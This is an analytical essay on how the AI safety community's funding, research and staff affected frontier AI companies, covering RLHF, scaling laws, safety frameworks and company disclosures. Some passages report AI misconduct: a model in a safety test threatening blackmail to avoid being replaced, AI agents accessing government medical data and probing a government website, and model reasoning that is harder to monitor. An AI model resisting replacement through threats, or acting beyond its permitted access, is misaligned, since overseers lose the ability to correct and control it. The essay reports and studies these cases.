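OpenAI (2024) quoted this email in a blog post to show that Musk had agreed to less openness, but the quotation in the main text ended just before the words about recruitment.

The exchange shows that Sutskever saw an idealistic public policy as a way to attract researchers, that he expected the company to abandon part of it, and that Musk did not object. It doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders used warnings of catastrophe in the same way. A company can adopt a policy of openness for one reason and drop it for another, but someone who warns of catastrophe may simply believe the warning. In their emails about hiring, none of the founders proposes talking about extinction to attract staff.

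OpenAI did not entirely hide its intention to become less open. In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer for Wired magazine saying that giving away research was best for now but might not be in the longer term. He gave the good of the world as the reason and did not mention recruitment.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

OpenAI announced $1 billion in funding commitments, a figure Musk had insisted on so that the lab would not sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. In February 2016, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to The Tech Emails Files, which indexes the trial exhibits. The nonprofit ended up raising far less than $1 billion. OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

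Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, pledged $30 million of this in 2017, or very roughly a fifth of the total. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. He said in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, a January 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, that much of the point had been to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time.

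Asked whether the grant had done harm, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, which is bad. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things. He also thought that without it, some other company would probably have been doing similar work with less interest in the risks, which is the replaceability argument applied to a whole company. He called the question "highly debatable".

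Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the grant was too small to matter much to a lab with such rich backers, OpenAI must have wanted Open Philanthropy to publicly support it as a safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. On Hoffman's reading, the arrangement resembles Selznick's formal co-optation, except that the outsider paid for its seat.

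The foundation also had close ties to the people it was funding. It disclosed in its published account of the grant that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025.

How much difference did the money make? In an online discussion of the grant, one commenter compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a result that impresses big investors. The chance of at least one such result in n draws is

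1 − 0.99^n

OpenAI's chance would have been 65% with only the roughly $105 million it raised from sources other than Open Philanthropy. Adding Open Philanthropy's $30 million would have increased that chance to 74%.

The 1% is invented, and the model treats success as all or nothing. One commenter replied that investors fund AI laboratories for reaching smaller milestones, so with less money OpenAI would have raised its next round sooner, perhaps at a lower valuation. A participant who had gone back through messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would never have started at "effectively 0%". That is surely right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old. It is harder to tell whether the foundation's approval persuaded worried researchers to work there, which another commenter thought mattered far more than the money.

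### Anthropic's first two rounds

Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with six former colleagues, partly because they thought OpenAI gave safety too little attention, according to Semafor's sources. Tallinn had known Amodei for years through Yudkowsky's institute and contacted him as soon as he heard the news. In May 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021) lists the other investors as James McClave, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and Moskovitz, who invested on Karnofsky's advice. Amodei said in a statement on the funding that the company wanted to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", so none of the investors could have thought they were funding safety work alone.

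Tallinn told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that a new competitor was also "proliferation". His general policy was to "displace money that doesn't care". By April 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he had co-founded, had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and Anthropic and other companies he had funded had not signed it. Tallinn still considered Anthropic by far the most careful of the companies, but he wasn't sure that anyone, including Anthropic, should be building such systems.

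If Tallinn's money displaced the same amount from careless investors, it did not speed Anthropic up, but its only benefits were influence over the company and a share of the profits. If other investors would not have put in that amount, he gained more influence but also helped to start another competitor. Tallinn has since argued that others would have invested, writing that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money and that in most alternative worlds venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start.

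Tallinn's influence seems to have been modest. He turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he saw a conflict of interest with his nonprofit work, and argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher, instead. By 2026, he told Manifold, the company had grown so much that each stakeholder had less and less say. He had played no direct part in its decision to hold back its Mythos model that spring, and said he could not make any company do something it did not want to do.

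Wei Dai, a computer scientist well known in the safety community, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, so as not to signal approval of the company's plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn also worried about signalling approval, and discussed it with Yudkowsky before investing. He has written that pointing to investors who shared its concerns may have helped Anthropic make its first hires, though he finds this unclear. If it did, the investors' reputations were worth more to the company than their money, since a venture capitalist could more easily have supplied the money.

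Tallinn is more confident about the effect of executives' own statements. He told Manifold that leaders who admit the danger have more legitimacy with their staff, many of whom understand that AI could get out of hand. He said leaders who dismiss the danger find it harder to hire talented people, and he called Meta's enormous pay offers "at least some evidence" of this. Tallinn is an investor who knows the heads of several of these companies, so his testimony is useful support for the claim that talking about risk helps them recruit. But Meta could also have made those offers because of its other weaknesses as an employer.

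In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried was then a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time and that funded much early AI safety work. He invested $500 million, about 71% of what Anthropic had raised in its two rounds, and received non-voting shares.

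Seven months later FTX collapsed, and in 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and the largest block went to an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi. Even if founders choose investors for their concern about safety, the shares can later pass to owners the founders didn't choose.

### Would the companies have existed anyway?

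In the discussion under Ellen's post, Ellen quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka thought that ideas from the safety community had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding all three companies and, with some uncertainty, that the community had had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports a similar point from Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI testing nonprofit METR. Filan said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something was going wrong.

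Habryka's two claims should be judged separately. The community could have been essential to founding a company without making AI arrive much sooner, because the same researchers might have done similar work for another employer.

The case is weakest for DeepMind. Tallinn invested after the first funding round and owned about 1% of the company. Hassabis and Legg wanted to build general AI anyway, and Google had its own deep learning team by 2011. An introduction to Thiel may have made DeepMind's first years easier, but that is weak evidence that worry about AI risk made a large difference.

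The case that worry about AI risk helped create OpenAI rests more on ideas than on money. According to Transformer, the company was founded partly because of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argued that machines smarter than people could destroy humanity. Musk said he and the others created OpenAI because they feared concentrated AI power. Without those fears, Altman might still have started an AI laboratory, but Musk probably wouldn't have paid for it, and leading researchers probably wouldn't have taken such large pay cuts to join it in 2015.

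Anthropic's founders might never have left OpenAI without their worry about safety, so that worry was probably essential to the company's existence. It is less clear whether safety-minded money was essential. Tallinn's claim that venture capitalists would have invested instead is plausible for the first $124 million, and Ellen, replying to him, accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway. The claim is less obviously true of the $580 million raised in April 2022, before Google invested $300 million and seven months before ChatGPT made AI companies fashionable with investors.

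These effects also depend on one another, because people started OpenAI and Anthropic partly out of fear of an earlier company. Altman wanted somebody other than Google, which had owned DeepMind since 2014, to build general AI first. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they did not trust it to be careful enough. Without DeepMind there might have been no OpenAI, and without OpenAI there would have been no Anthropic in its present form, so adding up the community's effect on the three foundings would count some of it more than once.

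The records also show that executives' warnings did not create the fear that made these funders want to fund the companies. Yudkowsky persuaded Tallinn, and it took Karnofsky years of argument with people outside the companies to accept that AI was a problem he could do something about. Executives' warnings may have helped these funders decide which company to trust.

### When the money flows back

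Anthropic's success has made some of its early backers much richer, and they are also among the main funders of the organisations that study and criticise AI companies. Tallinn says his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. His reasons are that founders can raise money easily, that his giving rises with his wealth, and that safety work needs more money if AI progresses faster. AI shares should be worth most in that last case, so they work as a kind of insurance.

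*Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) puts Anthropic's valuation in February 2026 at $380 billion, which made 1% of the company worth $3.8 billion. Tallinn told Manifold that the world spends at most about $1 billion a year on AI safety. One per cent of Anthropic could therefore pay for the whole field at its present size for nearly four years.

Until recently, though, Tallinn's investment in Anthropic had not produced much money for independent safety work. The fund through which he makes many of his grants gave $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, and he has said that about half of his giving happens elsewhere. But he has also said that the difficulty of selling shares in private companies was a big constraint, and that cryptocurrency prices affected how much he could give. His grants in those years are therefore weak evidence that investing in Anthropic pays for such work.

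Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The listing should make its shares much easier to sell, though early shareholders usually have to wait some months first. Employees will also have money to give. Dubach reports that the seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and Amodei wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Not all of this will go to AI safety, since Amodei presented the pledges as part of an answer to extreme inequality, and donors could fund work on malaria or animal welfare instead.

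Such donations create a conflict of interest for a nonprofit that judges Anthropic. A critical report could lower the share price and so reduce the value of the donors' gifts. It could also offend the donors, many of whom work at the company or have friends there. A pledge to give the shares away doesn't remove the conflict, because donors still want their gifts to be large.

One of the founders of the Future of Life Institute led Anthropic's first funding round. The institute publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety, and in 2025 Anthropic came first, with a C+. A panel of outside experts sets the grades, and Anthropic may well have deserved to come first. But it is hard to judge from outside whether the investment affected the ranking, so readers have a fair reason to check the panel's reasoning more closely.

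Tallinn's conduct is evidence that owning shares in a company need not stop someone from criticising it. While holding a stake in Anthropic, he helped to organise public calls for a pause and for a halt to superintelligence, either of which could have cost him a great deal of money. However, he is a billionaire who does not depend on an employer or a grant. A small nonprofit is in a weaker position. It can sell donated shares on the day they arrive so that it does not gain from a rising price, but if half its budget comes from Anthropic's staff, it will still have to ask them for money next year.

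## Once hired, do safety-minded staff speed up AI capabilities?

Safety-minded staff have almost certainly helped to make AI models more capable, but how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of them is much less certain. Two well-informed people argued about how much OpenAI's release of ChatGPT sped up the arrival of powerful AI. One ended up guessing 1 to 4 weeks, and the other 8 to 16 weeks.

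Staff who worry about AI can speed up its development in three ways. Some take capabilities jobs, as Coxon did by working on pretraining at Anthropic. Others do safety work that also makes models more useful. Their presence may also make a company look responsible, which could help it win over customers, regulators and new recruits.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Several of Anthropic's founders had already done a lot to advance AI capabilities at OpenAI. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, with Dario Amodei as the senior author. Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei co-founded Anthropic the next year.

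The team trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. As long as data and computing power were plentiful, loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew:

L = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, and N_c is a constant. Making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a 16% cut. The gain is modest but predictable, so a company could estimate how well a very large model would perform before spending millions of dollars on it.

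GPT-3 followed four months later with 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Tom Brown, another future co-founder of Anthropic, was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and Amodei was again the senior author.

Safety researchers also helped build the infrastructure for scaling language models. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that a safety project on language models had needed a lot of new scaling infrastructure because it ran alongside the work on GPT-2. Christiano thinks the main argument that safety-minded people did harm concerns their part in training language models, rather than their alignment research.

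Other companies were close to the same idea. Researchers at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had reported in 2017 that a model's errors fall predictably as its training data grows. But neither Baidu nor Google built a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, even though Google had invented the underlying design and owned far more chips. DeepMind announced a larger model, Gopher, in December 2021, after GPT-3 had shown that such models were worth the expense. Anthropic's founders therefore probably sped up the arrival of large language models by some months. That doesn't necessarily mean powerful AI will arrive months sooner, because rivals catch up and the supply of chips limits everyone.

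### How Anthropic came to lead

Anthropic was at first reluctant to advance AI capabilities. In March 2023, its *Core Views on AI Safety* explained that it generally didn't publish capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up progress. In spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic had trained a capable chatbot, the first version of Claude, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That is good evidence that worry about safety can slow a company down, because an earlier release might have started the commercial race that ChatGPT set off.

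Anthropic had not publicly promised to stay behind its rivals, and it argued that it needed frontier models to study their dangers. According to *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Anthropic told investors it would build a model 10 times more capable. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said did better than OpenAI's GPT-4 on most common tests. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first overall and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

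Anthropic's core business plan is now to have AI improve AI, according to Mowshowitz (2026), whose *Anthropic Files Its S-1* examines the document in which the company described itself to investors before going public. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this.

Anthropic does not see this as a betrayal. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wants "a race to the top on safety", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals have to compete with it on safety. For that to work, Anthropic needs models good enough to win customers.

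Without Anthropic, the best public model in November 2026 would have been GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out that month and was not far behind Anthropic's best. Anthropic's direct effect on the frontier is therefore smaller than one would guess from its ranking. It may have a larger effect by putting pressure on rivals. OpenAI might have moved more slowly without a competitor winning over programmers, but no published evidence shows by how much.

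### How many people do safety work?

Nobody outside the companies has a good count of their capabilities staff. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of about 373 full-time safety staff at four companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, Musk's AI company.

The other 96.6% include lawyers, recruiters and sales staff, so not all of them are making models more capable. If 4,000 (an invented figure) of the 11,000 built or studied models, safety staff would make up about 9% of that group. A count of full-time roles also misses engineers who spend part of their week on safety.

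Another measure is how companies divide their computing power. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish this division, and gave figures for Anthropic itself. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development computing from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week is a small sample, and the share of staff working on safety could be much higher than 6%, because a single training run can occupy thousands of chips but few people.

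Published research is a worse guide. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities and other work. But a company that keeps its capabilities research secret, as Anthropic said it did, will seem to do proportionally more safety research than it does.

None of these figures measures how many safety-minded people work on capabilities. At Anthropic, such people must once have been a large share of the staff, because Nolan reports that most early employees came from the safety community, and the company needed people to train Claude. It now has more than 5,000 employees, and many of the newer ones probably joined for reasons other than safety.

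### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The safety community has argued for years about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did more to make AI safe or to make it profitable. After pretraining, a model only predicts what text is likely to come next, so it may respond to a question with more questions. RLHF trains it to give answers people prefer.

People compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one, many thousands of times. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

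P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that chance to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made. Then the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the original model discourages nonsense that happens to score well.

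Reinforcement learning from human feedback came out of safety research. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. Christiano wrote that most researchers had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it worked, then move on to the harder problem of how people can supervise AI whose work they can't check unaided.

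OpenAI later turned the method into a product. In early 2022 it described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained first on examples written by people and then with RLHF. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. RLHF for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

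A cheap method from the safety team had done more to please users than making the model 100 times larger. RLHF did not give the small model more knowledge than GPT-3, though, and it made models slightly worse at some academic tests, a drop the researchers called an alignment tax. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

### Christiano's defence and Habryka's objection

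Two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano defended the work, arguing that RLHF mattered little to revenue at that point because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Christiano also thought that safety researchers are too few, and too uninterested in speed, to account for much of total progress. Christiano compared holding back methods that make AI do what people want to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters turn against them.

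Christiano also saw benefits. Advanced alignment problems are hard to work on before basic solutions exist, and RLHF lets researchers produce realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. Christiano's "wild guess" was that his own work at OpenAI had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

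In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka called this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. Habryka argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that the chatbot had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot, and that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was a convenient product and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

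Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they first seemed to. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would add only 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because the extra money would go more directly into building general AI and because Google and Microsoft were now racing each other. Another commenter doubted the totals and guessed that the big companies would invest closer to $50 billion, which would make $10 billion a fifth of that.

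These guesses are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. If imitation would have worked about as well, as Christiano believes, RLHF's share would be close to zero.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened users. Habryka took this behavior as a sign of what happens without RLHF, and considered the chatbot commercially unviable. This is only weak evidence against Christiano's claim about imitation, because the idea that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF was another commenter's guess.

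Christiano conceded that the more advanced methods RLHF was meant to prepare for needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. This helps the critics, because the safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent those years on other problems. If so, developing RLHF years early brought little of the safety benefit that was supposed to justify it.

### Do safety scores measure safety?

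If safety research and capabilities research produce the same results, a company can present one as the other. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this is possible by checking whether more capable models automatically do better on safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

The researchers took 26 chatbot models and their results on 12 ordinary tests, such as school mathematics and medical questions. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of results that varied most between models, and used that mix as each model's capability score. The score captured about 71% of the variation in results. They then ranked the models by capability and by safety, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

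| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answers very hard science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31% |
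| Sycophancy | Doesn't just tell users what they want to hear | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The first four benchmarks tracked capability more closely than the ordinary capability tests agreed with one another, which was 67.5% on average. About half of the study's benchmarks had this problem. The negative results are just as important, because more capable models flattered users more and knew more about weapons.

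This is good evidence that companies could pass off capability gains as progress on safety. It is much weaker evidence that safety staff speed up AI, because capability gains may cause the safety gains. A bigger model may avoid more misconceptions because it knows more, without any help from a safety researcher. Ren and colleagues also left out research into what goes on inside models, which has few standard tests, and they tested only models from 2024 or earlier.

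GPQA is a clearer case of safety work helping capabilities. Researchers wrote its questions partly to study how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. AI companies then adopted it as a standard measure of progress and quoted new models' scores when launching them.

Research on how models work has also helped people design new ones. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic's researchers described induction heads, small circuits that let a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text. Within a year, university researchers were using a test based on induction heads to help design H3, a new and faster kind of language model. The effect is real, but its size is hard to estimate.

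Newer research shows that safety training can also reduce capability. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) reports that training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them worse at reasoning. So the effect depends on the kind of safety work, and work on refusals may make a company's models less capable.

By 2026, safety work had become harder to separate from capabilities work. Anthropic states in its S-1 filing that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Someone who teaches Claude to run safety experiments reliably is probably also teaching it to run capabilities experiments.

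### Does a safety reputation pay?

A reputation for safety speeds up AI if it brings in money or people that a company then uses to train models. Anthropic advertises this reputation to investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on the cover that the company's legal structure reflects its commitment to AI safety. Fortune (2025) reported that this commitment appeared to have attracted some top engineers.

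Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, by Mowshowitz's count, so even a small effect on its fundraising would matter. If investors' trust in the company's carefulness brought in 1% of that total, a share chosen only for illustration, it brought in $1.4 billion. That is more than the world spends on AI safety in a year, by Tallinn's estimate. But investors had an obvious reason to invest even without that trust, since the company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

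Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic played down the danger of AI in the filing and tried to sound like a normal company. The filing includes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but US law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks. If Anthropic's leaders believed that talk of extinction sold shares, they would probably have given it more space.

Anthropic's safety commitments have hurt its relationship with the US government. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after it refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the label in September. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over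 AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company expects its views on safety could bring closer scrutiny and harsher regulation.

Safety researchers can also withdraw their approval. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Losing that approval may not matter to customers who choose Claude because it writes good code.

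### Would the advances have come soon anyway?

There is a fairly good case that others would have developed RLHF without safety-minded researchers. Academics had been training AI systems on human feedback since the 2000s, and the incentive to make chatbots useful grew as language models improved. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done the same thing or something equally good.

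Habryka answered that Schulman was worried about safety too. Other candidates had ties to OpenAI. Anthropic had RLHF early, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind used RLHF for Sparrow, a chatbot it described in September 2022, but Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of that work, had earlier led OpenAI's language model project. Habryka wanted an example from a company with no such ties, and Christiano did not offer one.

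This exposes a weakness in the argument that somebody else would have done the work. Each of these researchers could truthfully have made that argument, but the colleague with similar skills who was ready to step in was often another safety-minded researcher who could have made it too. A refusal by all of them could have delayed chatbots considerably, even though one person's refusal might have changed almost nothing.

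A delay might not have lasted, however. Christiano argued that slower progress early on leads to faster and more abrupt progress later, once companies realise how much they could gain by spending more. 80,000 Hours similarly argued that the supply of computing power could keep growing while AI research is delayed. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen replied that demand from AI companies helps drive that growth. They had bought so many chips that Nvidia, the main supplier, could not keep up, which gave it a reason to make more. If Ellen is right, a slower start for chatbots would also have meant fewer chips later.

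## Have safety-minded staff changed what the companies do?

Safety-minded staff have changed how frontier AI companies test their models, what they publish about them and, in a few cases, when they release them. It is harder to show that they have slowed anything for long. Most delays lasted weeks, executives made the final decisions, and several came when accidents, lawmakers or voters had already given the companies other reasons to delay.

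### The case for working inside

Much of the defence of working inside the companies rests on access. A tester at an outside nonprofit often gets a model only shortly before its release, or afterwards. A researcher at the company can test it during training and report its failures to the people who decide whether to launch it. Insiders also write the company's safety framework, and an executive who wants to break a published rule has to explain why. Executives also have reason to listen to researchers who might leave, because good ones are scarce.

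The defence is stronger still if good practice spreads to companies with few worried staff. Amodei (2026) describes trying to spread it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. If he is right, the recruitment that critics object to also helps improve the rest of the industry.

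Amodei's account also supports part of the critics' case, since he is a chief executive saying that a reputation for responsibility attracts staff. But he credits the company's practices rather than its warnings. In this passage he names neither a practice nor a rival that adopted one, so nobody can check his account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to pass Anthropic's screening, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters to recruits.

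Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place, and that Anthropic is therefore taking part in a race to build superintelligence for somewhat more influence over its rivals.

### The first safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework at a frontier AI company. It sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were, and set security and testing requirements for each level. If its safeguards fell behind its models' dangerous abilities, Anthropic would stop training stronger models until the safeguards caught up. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

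Safety-minded people clearly pressed for this. Anthropic's staff wrote the policy with advice from METR, then a testing group at Christiano's research nonprofit. So part of the credit belongs to the safety community outside the companies, which had worked out the idea and could endorse a company that adopted it.

Government pressure explains much of the later spread of safety frameworks. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Meta did so in February 2025, while LeCun was still its chief AI scientist. xAI published a draft the same month, although it had hardly any safety staff even by Olson's later count. Since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to have such a framework. Evidently a company can adopt one without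 having many worried employees. But governments were asking for something that insiders and their allies had already written and tried, and without that model governments might have settled for vaguer promises.

A framework matters only if it makes a company do something it would rather not do. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The protections included filters that used extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions. But about a week before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to guard against sophisticated thieves among its own staff.

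In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI used its framework to rate its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level no earlier model had reached. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety tests, and that it kept the most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

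The framework thus affected how OpenAI released Astra. It had little effect on timing, since OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating. The framework's effect is also hard to separate from that of ordinary prudence, because a company whose product can break into banks would probably restrict it anyway to avoid lawsuits and a government ban.

### Anthropic removes its pledge to stop

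Anthropic's promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind was the most demanding part of any company's framework. In February 2026, after about two and a half years, the company replaced it with a weaker condition. Anthropic would now consider a delay if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not have helped anyone. Anthropic also argued that tests were less conclusive than it had hoped, often failing to show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that governments had not produced binding rules to hold every company to the same standard. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for reducing them.

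These are serious reasons. If Anthropic had stopped alone, OpenAI and Google would have kept going, and Anthropic would have lost the money and influence that its strategy depends on. But this was foreseeable in 2023, and a pledge is meant to bind a company when keeping it has become difficult. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic benefited from the promise while recruiting its first thousand or so employees, then dropped it when it might have had to act on it.

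Some safety-minded staff supported the change. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, publicly defended the new policy. He thought rules that a company would never follow were worse than rules that accurately described what it would do. Critics might call this co-optation, since a former outsider was now explaining why his employer should have more freedom. It could equally be the honest judgement of someone who had learned how the rules worked. Either way, a company with many safety-minded staff can loosen its rules with the help of some of them.

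### Publishing their own models' failures

AI companies publish a surprising amount about their products' flaws. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its safety report described a test designed by the company's alignment researchers. In the test, the model worked at a fictional company, where it learned that an engineer was about to replace it and read emails showing that the engineer was having an affair. In 84% of the trials, it threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. The test produced alarming headlines around the world.

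Staff influence is easier to show for the publication of model failures than in most of the other cases, because the people who find the failures usually sign the papers about them. The practice of publishing them has also continued. Gonzales (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI had admitted the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than before. That admission gives cautious customers a reason to wait before using the model.

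xAI provides a rough comparison. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it in public for that. Its shortage of safety staff could explain the omission. But Google, which has many more of them, had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and taken about three weeks to publish even a short report. Having safety researchers on the payroll seems to help without being enough.

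The companies have been less open about accidents in the real world. In September 2026, Jasper Jackson wrote in Transformer that OpenAI had waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its AI agents had accessed government medical data (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Transluce, an outside AI evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not reported this, and had not confirmed it when the Associated Press covered it (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

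The difference makes sense because a test result is a research finding, which brings researchers credit and may even make the model sound impressively powerful, whereas an accident brings lawyers, regulators and angry victims. Insiders have therefore had the most success publishing the failures that do their employers the least harm.

### Two teams that OpenAI closed

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to use over those four years.

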